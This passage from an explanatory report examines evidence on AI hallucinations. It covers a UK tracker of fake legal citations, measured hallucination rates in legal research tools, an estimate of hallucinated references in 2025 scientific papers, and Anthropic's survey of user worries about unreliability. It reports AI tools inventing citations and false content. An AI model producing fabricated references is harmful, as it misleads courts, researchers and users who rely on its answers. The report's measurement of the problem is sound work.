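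For the same reasons, the counts do not show who makes the most mistakes. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, lists 64% of the British entries under people without a lawyer and 18% under lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not establish comparative error rates, and the list includes suspected and disputed cases.

Researchers can measure a hallucination rate when they choose the material themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though the tools retrieve legal documents before answering. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. That is at least 0.13% of that year's references,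 since the 111 million include other years as well. The rate for AI-written references must be higher, because this figure also covers references that people wrote without AI.

### What users worry about

Many users know that AI systems make mistakes. A version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries during one week in December 2025 for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

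In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 37% of people said that unreliability hinders good decisions, and 22% said that AI helps them decide. About four fifths of those who complained of unreliability had experienced it themselves. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions.

Anthropic's interviews are poor evidence of how often people give up on AI after seeing it fail. They included only people with Claude accounts, so anyone who had stopped using AI because of its errors was unlikely to take part. The interviewer also asked about people's hopes first, and then how AI might develop in ways that conflict with them, which is different from asking how far people trust its answers today.

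The survey also cannot show whether people mind unpredictable failures more than low average accuracy, because its category for unreliability combines general inaccuracy, invented citations and the work of checking answers. Someone who finds a chatbot wrong too often and someone who cannot tell when it is wrong would both fall into that category.
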